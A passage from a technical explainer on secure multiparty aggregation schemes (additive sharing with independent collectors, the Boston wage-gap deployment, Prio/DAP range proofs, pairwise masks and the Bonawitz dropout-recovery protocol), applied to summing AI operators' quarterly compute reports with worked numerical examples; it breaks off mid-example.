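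Without a trusted party to draw up the list, the operators need a voting procedure. *Perfectly-Secure Synchronous MPC with Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2022) describes one in which the parties vote separately on each participant, and it is designed so that all honest parties reach the same result. Deciding how long to wait before voting is harder, because when messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a party that refuses to answer from one whose message is late (*Concurrent Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Expected-Constant Rounds, Revisited*, 2023). Protocols for such networks go ahead once enough parties have taken part, so anyone who can delay messages can influence whose figures count. Operators that report once a quarter can set a deadline of several days, so a slow connection is unlikely to keep anyone out.

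## Sending shares to a few independent collectors

Operators can send their shares to two or three independent collectors instead of exchanging them with competitors. The collectors might be a regulator, an audit firm and an industry association. Each operator splits its report, sends one share to each collector and goes offline, without ever contacting the other operators.

Suppose the five operators use two collectors, a regulator and an audit firm, with R = 10,000. Each operator draws the regulator's share at random and works out the audit firm's share from it. For A, this is

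412 − 6,203 = −5,791 ≡ 4,209 (mod 10,000).

| | Regulator's share | Audit firm's share | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,203 | 4,209 | 412 |
| B | 1,974 | 8,391 | 365 |
| C | 9,516 | 774 | 290 |
| D | 3,087 | 7,031 | 118 |
| E | 7,640 | 2,435 | 75 |
| Subtotal | 8,420 | 2,840 | 1,260 |

Each collector adds up its own column. The regulator is also the aggregator here, so the audit firm sends it the subtotal of 2,840, and the regulator calculates 8,420 + 2,840 = 11,260 ≡ 1,260.

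This takes 11 messages (ten shares and one subtotal), compared with 25 when the five operators exchange shares among themselves. With 100 operators, it would take 201 messages instead of 10,000.

### Missing operators and missing collectors

Suppose D backs out before sending anything. The regulator's column now adds up to 5,333 and the audit firm's to 5,809. Together they make 11,142, or 1,142 modulo 10,000, the correct total for the other four. Nobody has to contact A, B, C or E again, because each operator's random number cancels within its own row. An operator also can't block the total by going silent after sending its shares, since it has nothing left to do.

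A report still makes the total wrong if only some of its shares arrive, as it does when operators hold the shares. Before adding anything, the two collectors therefore need to compare lists of the operators whose shares they have received, and count only those on both lists.

Losing a collector is much worse than losing an operator. Without the audit firm's 2,840, the regulator's 8,420 is consistent with every possible total, and all five operators have to split their reports again. Threshold sharing avoids this, but it needs at least three collectors. With only two, the threshold would have to be one, so each collector could read the reports alone. With three collectors and a threshold of two, any two can produce the total if the third fails. Any two can also collude to read every report, whereas with additive shares all three would have to collude.

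A collector can guard against a computer crash by keeping a backup of its shares, but a backup doesn't help if the collector refuses to cooperate. If two rival states each appointed one collector, either state could veto any total.

### At least one collector must keep its shares to itself

The reports stay private as long as at least one collector keeps its shares secret, because a single missing share leaves every figure equally possible. But if the audit firm gives the regulator its share of 4,209, the regulator can add it to 6,203 and recover A's figure of 412.

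Colluding operators are less of a threat than before because they hold no shares of anyone else's report, but they can still subtract their own figures from a published total.

The choice of collectors is therefore the most important decision in this design. An audit firm is a poor choice if the regulator can legally order it to hand over its files. Bodies with opposing interests are better. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes a 2008 Danish auction in which 1,229 farmers submitted secret bids to trade sugar-beet contracts. The sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and the research project that supplied the technology held the shares. Danisco, as the buyer, and the growers, as the sellers, had little reason to reveal their data to each other. A treaty could copy this with one collector from each side, though this would give each side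 a veto.

Finding willing collectors can be hard. *Flock* (Kaviani, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes the search for independent organizations as slow, manual and expensive, because each must be secure, reliably online and well regarded by users. That description applies to services that run all day, such as digital wallets. Adding up five numbers every quarter requires much less, and an audit firm could probably do it on one well-guarded laptop.

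The collectors should use their own machines rather than rent servers. Kaviani and colleagues note that a cloud company's administrators can access the accounts on its machines, and with compute reports, the cloud companies are the operators. If the regulator and the audit firm both rented servers from A, A's staff could combine the shares and read every competitor's report.

### The Boston pay-gap study

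The best-documented use of two collectors is a wage survey in Boston. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which the mayor set up, wanted to measure pay gaps from employers' payroll records. Employers supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if their figures leaked. Possible intermediaries also worried about lawsuits, according to Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) in *PETs in Practice*. Boston University then offered to build a system that would keep each employer's data hidden from both the university and the Council.

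Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, set out the protocol:

1. The Council creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key, with which only the Council can decrypt it. It gives the public key to the university's server and emails a session code to the employers.
2. Employer i has a figure sᵢ and draws a random mask mᵢ. It sends the masked figure rᵢ = sᵢ + mᵢ to the server, along with the mask, which it has encrypted with the Council's public key.
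3. The server adds up the masked figures.
4. The Council downloads this sum and the encrypted masks. It decrypts the masks, adds them up and subtracts them from the sum.

All the arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴, so the figures, masks and sums are 64-bit numbers. The masks drop out:

Σrᵢ − Σmᵢ = Σ(sᵢ + mᵢ) − Σmᵢ = Σsᵢ (mod 2⁶⁴).

This is additive sharing in a slightly different form. If A used the Boston protocol with R = 10,000 and a mask of 5,791, the server would receive 412 + 5,791 = 6,203, the same number as the regulator's share in the table. The Council would subtract 5,791, which has the same effect as adding the audit firm's 4,209.

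Each employer filled in a table of total earnings by gender and job category, and the software ran the protocol separately for every cell. Because the server stored the encrypted masks, the Council needed to be online only at the start and the end. The employers could come and go during a session, which typically lasts two weeks. The university did not even learn the totals.

The server holds both halves of every report, although one half is encrypted, so anyone who copied the database and obtained the Council's private key could read every report. The first version used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which were short even by 2016 standards. Lapets and colleagues mention that the server could keep only a running total and discard each masked figure immediately, which would make spying harder but not impossible.

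The protocol also assumes that the university and the Council are honest-but-curious and don't collude. Lapets and colleagues argue that this assumption was reasonable because both wanted the study to succeed and would have risked legal liability by looking at the data. A dishonest university could have given employers its own public key instead of the Council's, or a web page that didn't mask the figures. AI operators could prevent both by writing or inspecting their own software and getting the key directly from the second collector.

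Employers could correct mistakes by submitting again. The server indexed each submission by a scrambled version of the employer's email address, so a new submission overwrote the old one. Corrections had to be made before the server added up the figures, because a second total after a correction can expose the employer that made it. The server released a total only after at least five employers had submitted data.

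### Why the Boston team built its own software

The team first considered having the employers pass a running sum from one to the next. This would have required everyone to keep the software running for days or weeks, and a single correction would have meant starting again.

The team then tried Viff, an open-source system for computing on secret shares, which normally requires every participant to run a server. It adapted Viff so that employers could use a web browser and only two servers did the computing. But both servers had to stay online throughout, and the Council didn't have the expertise to run one. The university could have run both, but then it would have held both shares of each employer's data.

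Sharemind, a commercial system from Estonia, needed three computing parties and considerable expertise. Outsiders could not inspect its closed source code. A web version came with ready-made hosts, but their servers were outside the United States, and American employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the hosts colluded. Operators covered by a treaty between rival states would face the same uncertainty about at least one collector.

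Another advantage of the simple protocol was that executives could understand it. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the project took two years from start to deployment, partly because the university spent so long explaining the method to employers. Even so, some employers insisted that the university and the Council sign non-disclosure agreements for data that was meaningless to either of them alone. Lapets and colleagues suggest a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties instead. That seems a better model for compute reports too, because the mathematics can't prevent the collectors from colluding.

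### Later rounds and current software

About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. The second round covered more than 112,000 employees with $11 billion in annual earnings, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. The 2017 round covered 114 companies with 166,705 employees, roughly 16% of the area's workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues (2018) in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*.

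Participation has since gone up and down. The share was about 14% in 2021 (Boston Women's Workforce Council, *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data*, 2021) and 17% in 2023 (Wojtanik, *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*). The latest round, in 2025, covered 101 organizations and 125,000 employees, or about 11% (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*, 2026).

The measured gender gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. Some of that fall may have come from changes in the group of participating employers, but the sums alone can't show how much. The Council can't remove the departed employers from the 2023 totals. A regulator with a voluntary compute-reporting scheme would have the same problem if its total dropped after an operator left.

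Changing the modulus after the reports have come in is awkward, as a related survey showed. In March 2018, nine companies used a version of the Boston software to add up four figures about their dealings with minority-owned businesses for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce. One company's figure exceeded the software's limit of 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion, so the team switched to a modulus of 2⁴⁰ in the middle of the session.

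The collectors can't switch to a larger modulus and keep the old shares. In the table above, A's shares add up to 10,412, which is 412 modulo 10,000. If the collectors changed R to 100,000, the same shares would give 10,412 instead of 412. The Boston team rebuilt all the shares through another joint computation, without seeing the figures behind them. It learned only that one company's figure exceeded the limit, which, as Lapets and colleagues point out, anyone could infer from public earnings reports.

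The university has since written new software, in a repository that dates from March 2023 and had code changes up to May 2025. According to the repository's description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the employer's browser splits each cell into Shamir shares and encrypts some of them with the Council's public key. When the session ends, the server adds up the unencrypted shares, and the Council decrypts the rest and recombines the shares to get the totals.

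Shamir's method normally helps when a collector goes missing, but here there are still only two parties. If the Council loses its private key, the server has too few readable shares to recover the total. According to the description, the browser also encrypts one more share than the threshold. If the Council can decrypt that many shares of one employer's table, it can rebuild the table by itself. Anyone reusing the code for compute reports should check this first.

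### Estonian IT companies

In Estonia, the companies that contributed the data also hosted the servers. ITL, the country's association of IT and telecommunications companies, had over 60 members (Talviste, 2011, *Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis*) and wanted fresher business statistics than the government's annual report. It planned to collect revenue, staff numbers, export share and added value twice a year, and labor costs, training costs and profit once a year. ITL's board consisted of the heads of competing companies, so members had good reason not to send it their figures.

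*Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2012) describes the system that ITL adopted in early 2011. It ran on Sharemind, and three ITL members hosted it: Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, and the hosting companies Microlink and Zone Media. A web form split each figure into three additive shares modulo 2³² and sent one to each host over an encrypted connection.

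Each host checked with ITL's website that the submission came from a logged-in member and wasn't a repeat. The form counted as submitted only after all three hosts confirmed they had saved their shares, which prevented partly delivered reports.

ITL asked for sorted lists instead of sums. The servers sorted each indicator separately and removed the names, so that nobody could match a company's revenue with its profit. Sorting is harder than adding because a host can't tell from its own shares which of two figures is larger. The hosts have to exchange further messages for every comparison. Sharemind's protocols are secure against only one curious host, while a plain sum of additive shares would be safe even if two of the three hosts pooled their shares.

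A sorted list also reveals much more than a total. For A to E, the list would be 412, 365, 290, 118 and 75, and anyone who knows the industry could guess which company reported which number.

Twelve companies answered a survey during the second collection. Seven said they had submitted their data because of the security measures, and the other five said they would have submitted it anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, but it suggests that secret sharing can persuade some reluctant companies to take part.

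A single administrator set up all three hosts' servers and ran the computations, because the hosts were providing the servers for free and wanted to save effort. Talviste points out that this person could have reconstructed the original figures. Cybernetica's *In Depth Industry Market Analysis and Reports using Sharemind Technologies* calls the hosts a perfect fit for the privacy assumption because they were competitors, but sharing an administrator made them less independent. Collectors of compute reports would need separate administrators as well as separate owners.

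ITL used the system only twice, both times in 2011. The board then decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. Since nobody had forced the companies to use secret sharing, this may mean that the figures weren't very sensitive. All seven indicators became public about half a year later anyway, whereas operators' compute figures do not become public.

### Checking reports that nobody can read

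A collector sees only random-looking shares, so it can't tell whether an operator has entered an impossible figure. *Prio* (2017), a system for collecting statistics from large numbers of users, solves this with far less computation than the general zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier. Each participant also writes a proof that its figure is in the permitted form and splits the proof into shares. The servers, which act as the collectors, check the proof together by exchanging a few hundred bytes, without learning the figure.

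One way to prove that a number is within range is to share its binary digits. Ten digits can represent any number from 0 to 1,023. An operator shares each digit separately, and the proof shows that every one is 0 or 1, which is true of a number b exactly when b(b − 1) = 0. The collectors can then combine the digits into shares of the report. If A entered 4,120 instead of 412, the number would need 13 digits, and A couldn't produce a valid proof. (The modulus has to be prime for this, as in Shamir's method.)

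The extra work is modest. With five servers around the world, *Prio* was 5.7 times slower than a system without privacy protection, while a comparison system with conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, each submission took 26 milliseconds on the participant's computer and less than 2 milliseconds on the servers. Both delays would be negligible for five reports a quarter.

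The proofs constrain the operators but not the collectors, which could still falsify their subtotals.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is standardizing this approach. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) specifies how participants send encrypted shares to two servers, which check and add them up. Neither server sees an individual figure as long as at least one is honest. The protocol works with several methods descended from *Prio*, including one that adds lists entry by entry, so it could handle compute reports with separate entries for training and inference. Confusingly for this section, it calls the two servers "aggregators" and the party that receives the total the "collector".

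Each task has its own minimum number of reports in a total. The IETF's *DAP-Taskprov* (2026), a companion draft to the protocol, lists this minimum batch size among a task's privacy settings. If the five AI operators set it to five, any one of them could block the total by not submitting a report. A minimum of four would allow a total with one operator absent.

The protocol is not yet a standard. The twentieth numbered draft came out in October 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but the IETF's tracker still lists the document as needing a revision and a write-up before it goes to the steering group for approval. The working group had aimed to submit it in December 2023. Operators could adopt the draft now, but they would need to agree on one version, since many of the revisions have changed the messages the computers exchange.

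## Pairwise masks that cancel in the sum

With pairwise masks, an operator sends a single number to the aggregator instead of several shares to different parties. Each pair of operators first agrees in private on a mask, a random number from 0 to R − 1. One operator adds the mask to its report and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels when the aggregator adds up the numbers.

Suppose A, B and C again use R = 10,000, and in each pair the operator whose letter comes first adds the mask. A and B agree on 6,158, A and C on 2,734, and B and C on 9,025.

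| | Report | Mask A–B | Mask A–C | Mask B–C | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | +6,158 | +2,734 | | 9,304 |
| B | 365 | −6,158 | | +9,025 | 3,232 |
| C | 290 | | −2,734 | −9,025 | 8,531 |
| Sum | 1,067 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,067 |

The masked figures add up to 21,067, which is 1,067 modulo 10,000.

For n operators, let xᵢ be the report of operator i, and let sᵢⱼ be the mask that i shares with a later operator j. Operator i sends

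yᵢ = xᵢ + (sum of sᵢⱼ over all j > i) − (sum of sⱼᵢ over all j < i) (mod R).

Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masked figures and the reports have the same sum.

### What the masked figures reveal

If the masks are uniformly random, the masked figures reveal nothing beyond their total. The n operators' masked figures look like n numbers drawn at random from all combinations with the right sum. Bonawitz and colleagues state this as a lemma and omit the proof, which is a short induction on n.

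Two operators who share a mask s send x₁ + s and x₂ − s. Since s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to R − 1, so is x₁ + s. The second masked figure must equal x₁ + x₂ minus the first, so the lemma holds for two operators.

Suppose the lemma holds for n − 1 operators, and a newcomer joins and shares a mask with one of them, say A. The newcomer subtracts the mask from its report, so its masked figure is equally likely to be any number. A adds the mask, which changes the sum of the older operators' masked figures, but every combination with the new sum is still equally likely. The lemma therefore holds for n operators too. If the newcomer also shares masks with other operators, their masked figures shift in the same way and the lemma still holds.

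In the table, the aggregator can't rule out that A reported 312 and B reported 465, because with a mask of 6,258 between them instead of 6,158, they would still have sent 9,304 and 3,232.

Colluding operators can remove only the masks they know. If C gives its two masks to the aggregator, the aggregator can reduce A's masked figure to 412 + 6,158 = 6,570 and B's to 365 − 6,158 ≡ 4,207. The mask between A and B still hides both reports. The aggregator learns that they add up to 777, which it could have found by subtracting C's 290 from the total. Additive sharing gives the same protection.

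### The dining cryptographers

The idea goes back to *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988), which uses a puzzle to introduce a system for anonymous messages. Three cryptographers at a restaurant learn that somebody is paying their bill anonymously. They want to know whether it is one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague. Each pair flips a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three is paying.

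Each coin is a pairwise mask with R = 2. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, two different coins add up to 1 modulo 2, and two matching coins add up to 0. Every coin enters the sum twice and cancels, which leaves only the payer's 1. Chaum mentioned that the method also works with larger numbers, but wrote that this "seems to offer little practical advantage". He was probably right for sending messages bit by bit, but adding up compute reports requires larger numbers.

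Chaum also showed that not every pair needs a mask. After removing the masks they know, colluders learn only the sum for each group of participants still connected by unknown masks. Five operators in a ring would need five masks instead of ten, but any operator's two neighbors could work together to uncover its report.

Five companies can easily manage ten masks, but a hundred operators would have 4,950 pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) identifies pairing every participant with every other as the major drawback of the method by Bonawitz and colleagues, because the server needs help from all remaining participants whenever one drops out. A later variant pairs each participant with only a limited number of randomly chosen partners.

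### Additive shares as masks

Additive sharing produces masked figures too, by a longer route. In the additive example with these three operators, A sent B a share of 7,316 and received 2,951 in return. A's subtotal contains its report minus the shares it sent plus the shares it received, so the exchange with B adds 2,951 − 7,316 ≡ 5,635 to A's report and subtracts the same number from B's. The exchange with C adds 9,043 − 4,508 = 4,535. The result,

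412 + 5,635 + 4,535 = 10,582 ≡ 582 (mod 10,000),

is the subtotal that A sent to the aggregator. In effect, each pair has built its mask from two random numbers instead of one.

The secure-sum protocol of Abbe and colleagues therefore belongs to both families. Their worked example has three parties with the secret numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each number may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the parties calculate modulo 3. They begin by sending one another random numbers:

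| | To party 1 | To party 2 | To party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From party 1 | | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| From party 2 | 1.1 | | 2.3 |
| From party 3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | |

Party 1 adds what it received and subtracts what it sent:

0.1 + 1.1 + 0.3 − 1.4 − 2.1 = −2 ≡ 1 (mod 3).

Party 2 gets 1.1 and party 3 gets 1.5. All three publish their results, which add up to 3.6, or 0.6 modulo 3. Abbe and colleagues ran the example many times with the same secrets and new random numbers each time, and plotted the published results. The points spread evenly over all the combinations that add up to 0.6 modulo 3, consistent with the lemma.

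### Three banks over 99 quarters

Abbe and colleagues' test using three banks' real-estate loans shows what repeated reporting would look like. They worked in billions of dollars, allowed each bank a figure from 0 to 10,000 and calculated modulo 30,000. Every quarter, the banks exchanged six new random numbers and published three masked figures. On a chart, the masked figures look like noise, but their sum modulo 30,000 exactly equals the banks' combined lending.

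The run was only a simulation, and *Privacy-Preserving Network Analytics* (Hastings, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2020) lists the paper among several that discuss such methods for financial risk without providing an implementation. A further weakness is that the security proof assumes no bank cheats.

Abbe and colleagues also note that two secure sums are enough to compute a Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. The operators would add up their reports in one round and the squares of their reports in another. For A to E, the squares add up to 406,618, and dividing by 1,260² gives an index of about 0.26. The modulus would have to be much larger, since five squares could add up to almost 20 million. The index could help a regulator that worries about competition, but with only three operators it would reveal individual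 reports. A could subtract its own figures from both totals and learn that the other two reports add up to 655 and their squares to 217,325, which is only possible if the reports are 365 and 290.

### Does secrecy make operators honest?

Abbe and colleagues concede that the arithmetic can't guarantee truthful inputs, and that regulators would still need random examinations and severe penalties. But they argue that banks would have a strong incentive to tell the truth. A bank's main reason to distort its figures is to keep them from competitors, and the masks already hide them. Lying would bring no apparent benefit and could damage the bank's reputation. The whole industry would also gain from accurate totals, which it could use to see when debt was rising too far.

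This argument is convincing for an operator that fears only its rivals, but not for one that would gain from a lower total. Suppose a treaty caps the sector at 1,200 units a quarter. The five operators' true total is 1,260, but A reports 340 instead of 412, so the aggregator gets 1,188, which is under the cap. Masks do not remove A's motive to lie, because A wants a lower total. They also make the lie safer for A, because no official sees the 340.

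Wanting an accurate total doesn't give an operator much reason to report truthfully either. A knows that it left out 72 units, so it can add them back to the published 1,188 and become the only operator that knows the true total. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) describe the same problem for parity, which is a sum modulo 2. If everyone else tells the truth, an agent that wants to know more than the others has an incentive to lie, because it can correct the answer for itself while they get the wrong one. In a majority vote, a liar generally can't work out the true result.

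Honest reporting therefore still depends on inspections, but masked figures leave evidence for an inspector. In the three-operator example, A's masked figure of 9,304 and its masks of 6,158 and 2,734 are consistent only with a report of 412. An inspector could ask B and C for their copies of the masks, work out what A had reported, and compare it with A's logs. B might lie about its mask to frame A, so Chaum suggested that the two members of each pair give each other digital signatures for the secrets they share. The operators would then have to keep their signed masks until the audit was over, which would give a thief more time to steal them.

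### One key exchange for many quarters

Operators don't need to exchange new random numbers every quarter the way the banks did. Diffie–Hellman key agreement lets two parties create a shared secret from messages that anyone may read.

A toy version uses the prime 23 and the base 5, which everybody knows. A picks the secret exponent 7 and publishes 5⁷ ≡ 17 (mod 23). B picks 10 and publishes 5¹⁰ ≡ 9. A then raises B's number to its own exponent, and B does the same with A's number:

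9⁷ ≡ 4 and 17¹⁰ ≡ 4 (mod 23).

Both results equal the remainder when 5⁷⁰ is divided by 23, so A and B now share the number 4. An eavesdropper who has seen 17 and 9 would need one of the exponents to compute it, and with a prime as small as 23, trial and error finds one easily. Real systems use very large numbers and rely on the assumption that the search would take too long.

The two operators turn the shared number into a seed, a short random-looking key. They feed the seed and the name of the reporting period into a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed. A and B can each calculate their mask for the first quarter of 2027 without contacting each other, and the next quarter's mask will look unrelated. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026)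 uses the same reasoning to argue that, in a related design, observing many rounds gives a server no more insight into individual figures than observing one, if the inputs differ in every round.

*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) is a system for phones built around such reusable secrets. Earlier protocols needed a new setup for every sum. Over ten sums, *Flamingo* was three times as fast as the best of them, including its own setup time.

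*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (Ahluwalia, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) applies pairwise masks to a group about as small as the AI operators. It simulates three industrial gas plants, treated as independent companies, that plan their deliveries together for 31 days. A coordinator needs the sum of the plants' planned shipments many times a day, but not the individual plans. Ahluwalia and colleagues recommend including the day, the round and the plants' identities in the generator's input so that no mask repeats. They chose masks because each plant sends only one message per round after setup. Five operators would send 5 messages, compared with 45 for threshold sharing if all shares passed through the coordinator. For a quarterly report, the bigger advantage is probably that no operator has to wait for another's shares.

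The operators have to make sure the published numbers are genuine. If the aggregator passes them on, it could replace B's number with its own, agree on a secret with A in B's name, and do the same to the other operators. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a public register in which participants can enter keys only for themselves. A handful of companies could instead read their numbers to one another at a meeting.

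A rival state could also record the masked figures today and unmask them if it later learned to break the key agreement. Chaum described an alternative that avoids this risk, in which one member of each pair tosses coins in advance and gives the other a copy of the results on an optical disk. This would suit compute reports because they are short. A report with 30 entries of eight bytes uses 240 bytes of mask per pair each quarter, so one megabyte of random numbers would last a pair about 1,000 years. If both operators erased each mask after use, a later theft would not expose old reports, but an inspector would have no old masks to check.

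### What a reused mask gives away

Suppose a software error makes A, B and C use their first-quarter masks again in the second quarter.

| | First masked figure | Second masked figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,304 | 9,347 | +43 |
| B | 3,232 | 3,207 | −25 |
| C | 8,531 | 8,636 | +105 |
| Sum | 1,067 | 1,190 | +123 |

The masks cancel in the last column, so the aggregator learns exactly how much each operator's compute rose or fell. C's jump of 105 units, more than a third of its previous report, might be the start of a large training run. If the aggregator discovers one of C's reports by other means, it can calculate the other. Both totals are correct, so nobody would notice the error from the results.

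The same thing can happen within a single quarter. If A used one mask for both its training and its inference entries, the aggregator could subtract one masked entry from the other and learn that they differed by 88 units. The input to the pseudorandom function should therefore include the entry number as well as the period.

### Repeated sums of meter readings

*Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data* (Shi, Chan and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for sums that recur on a schedule. Its examples include electricity meters that record a household's use every 15 minutes and companies that report their revenue every week. A trusted dealer gives each participant a secret key and the aggregator another, chosen so that all the keys add up to zero. Participants use these keys instead of sharing masks in pairs.

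In each period t, everybody calculates the same public number H(t) and raises it to the power of their own key. Multiplying the results gives H(t)⁰ = 1, so they cancel just as pairwise masks do. Participant i uses its result to hide its figure xᵢ, by sending

g^(xᵢ) × H(t)^(keyᵢ),

where g is another public number. The aggregator multiplies everything it receives, along with its own H(t)^(key₀), and gets g^(total).

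The aggregator then has to search for the exponent. The number of steps grows with the square root of the largest possible total, so the search is practical only for fairly small totals. With five operators each reporting up to 1,999 units, it would take about 100 steps. Shi and colleagues estimated that hiding a figure would take 0.6 milliseconds on a desktop computer of the time.

An outsider who intercepts every message in this scheme can't calculate the total without the aggregator's key. Pairwise masks don't provide this protection by themselves, but the operators can add it by encrypting their messages to the aggregator. The dealer is a serious weakness, however, because it knows every key. Shi and colleagues mention that the participants could run the setup jointly instead, but they would have to repeat it whenever anyone joined or left. With pairwise masks, a new operator only has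 to agree on a seed with each of the others.

Shi and colleagues' security proof assumes that each honest participant masks only one figure per period. An operator that corrected its report and resent it under the same mask would reveal the size of the correction.

### One missing operator turns the total into noise

Suppose all five operators use pairwise masks and E's masked figure never arrives. The masks among A, B, C and D cancel as usual, but each of these operators has also added a mask that E was supposed to subtract. If those masks are 3,871, 9,406, 4,552 and 7,218, the aggregator gets

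1,185 + 25,047 = 26,232 ≡ 6,232 (mod 10,000)

instead of 1,185, the true total for the four. Different masks could have produced any number from 0 to 9,999.

Additive sharing handles an operator that never sends anything better, because the others can leave it out. With pairwise masks, the seeds are set up only once, so the others automatically include their masks with E unless they know before sending their figures that E won't report. If E is absent without warning, those masks don't cancel and the total is wrong.

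Shi and colleagues' method also fails if anyone is missing, and they left the repair as an open problem. *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2011) proposed a version that still works when participants are missing. In Bonawitz and colleagues' method, the remaining participants help remove the leftover masks. Shi and colleagues identified a conflict that any repair has to address. If the aggregator can recover the total for A to D when E is absent, it may also be able to do so when E is present, and the difference between that total and the full one would expose E's report.

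## Recovering the total when an operator drops out

When E's masked figure never arrives, the sum of the other four still contains the masks they share with E, which add up to 25,047 in the last example. The best-known way to remove them is the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. It has five rounds and two kinds of mask, and each part fixes a failure in a simpler version.

### Asking the others for their seeds

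The simplest repair is for the aggregator to announce that E has dropped out and ask A, B, C and D for the seed each shares with E. It uses their replies to work out the four masks (3,871, 9,406, 4,552 and 7,218), then subtracts them to get the total, 1,185.

This works only if all four reply. If D drops out before replying, the aggregator can't remove the 7,218, because only D and E know the seed that produced it. The aggregator then has to leave out D's figure as well and ask A, B and C for the seeds they share with D. C might then drop out too, and each new dropout requires another round of requests. In the worst case, there are as many rounds as operators.

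Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having the operators prepare for dropouts. Anyone who knows E's secret exponent from the Diffie–Hellman key agreement can combine it with the public numbers of A to D and calculate all four seeds. E therefore splits its exponent with Shamir's threshold sharing and gives every operator a share. The aggregator can then rebuild the exponent from any t shares. One round of replies is enough, however many operators are missing, as long as at least t operators reply.

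### The late message and the self-mask

This repair creates a new problem when an operator is slow rather than absent. Suppose E sends its masked figure, 75 − 25,047 ≡ 5,028, but the network delivers it an hour late. By then the aggregator has rebuilt E's exponent and knows that E's masks add up to 25,047. It can calculate

5,028 + 25,047 = 30,075 ≡ 75 (mod 10,000),

which is E's report. A dishonest aggregator doesn't even need a delay. It can receive E's figure on time, claim that E has dropped out, and collect the shares of E's exponent.

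The solution is a self-mask, a second random number that each operator adds to its own report. The operator generates it from a random seed that no other operator knows, and hands out shares of this seed along with the shares of its exponent. If E's self-mask is 1,264, E sends 5,028 + 1,264 = 6,292. An aggregator that has rebuilt E's exponent can now remove only the pairwise masks. This leaves 1,339, which is E's report of 75 plus the self-mask, and is consistent with every possible report.

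Self-masks don't cancel in the sum, so the aggregator needs help to remove them. Once it has the figures, it declares each operator counted or missing. The others then reveal their shares of the operator's self-mask seed if it was counted, or of its exponent if it is missing. They must never reveal both for the same operator, because the aggregator could then remove every mask on that operator's report.

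### The five rounds

The full protocol runs as follows.

1. **Advertise keys.** Each operator creates two secret exponents and the two matching public numbers. It signs the public numbers and sends them to the aggregator, which passes them on to everyone.
2. **Share keys.** Each operator draws a self-mask seed. It splits the seed and its first exponent into shares with threshold t, encrypts each share for the operator that should receive it, and sends the shares through the aggregator.
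3. **Send masked figures.** Each operator works out its pairwise masks with the operators whose shares it has received. It adds these masks and its self-mask to its report and sends the result.
4. **Confirm the counted set.** The aggregator circulates a list of the operators whose figures have arrived. Each operator signs the list, and the aggregator passes the signatures on.
5. **Unmask.** Each operator checks that at least t operators have signed the same list. It then sends its shares of the self-mask seeds of everyone on the list, and its shares of the exponents of those who shared keys but are not on it.

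If fewer than t operators complete a round, the protocol stops without a total.

E uses the second exponent only to encrypt the shares. If E used one exponent for both encryption and masking, the aggregator could rebuild that exponent after E dropped out and decrypt the messages passed on in round 2. Those messages contain enough shares to rebuild E's self-mask seed, so E's report would have no protection if it arrived late.

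Operators also need new exponents and seeds every quarter. With plain pairwise masks, they could keep one set of keys for years, but here reusing keys could expose earlier reports. If E dropped out in the third quarter, the aggregator would rebuild E's exponent and could then calculate E's pairwise masks for the first two quarters too. It would already know E's self-masks from computing those quarters' totals, so it could read E's earlier reports.

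### E leaves at three different moments

The effect of a dropout depends on when it happens. Take all five operators with t = 4 and R = 10,000. If everyone stays until round 3, the numbers might look like this:

| | Report | Masks among A–D | Masks with E | Self-mask | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 4,263 | 3,871 | 2,503 | 1,049 |
| B | 365 | 4,713 | 9,406 | 7,719 | 2,203 |
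| C | 290 | 6,531 | 4,552 | 4,086 | 5,459 |
| D | 118 | 4,493 | 7,218 | 9,653 | 1,482 |
| E | 75 | | 4,953 | 1,264 | 6,292 |
| Sum | 1,260 | 0 | 0 | 5,225 | 6,485 |

The second column of numbers combines the three masks each operator has with the others in that group. E subtracts all four of its masks, which gives −25,047, or 4,953 modulo 10,000.

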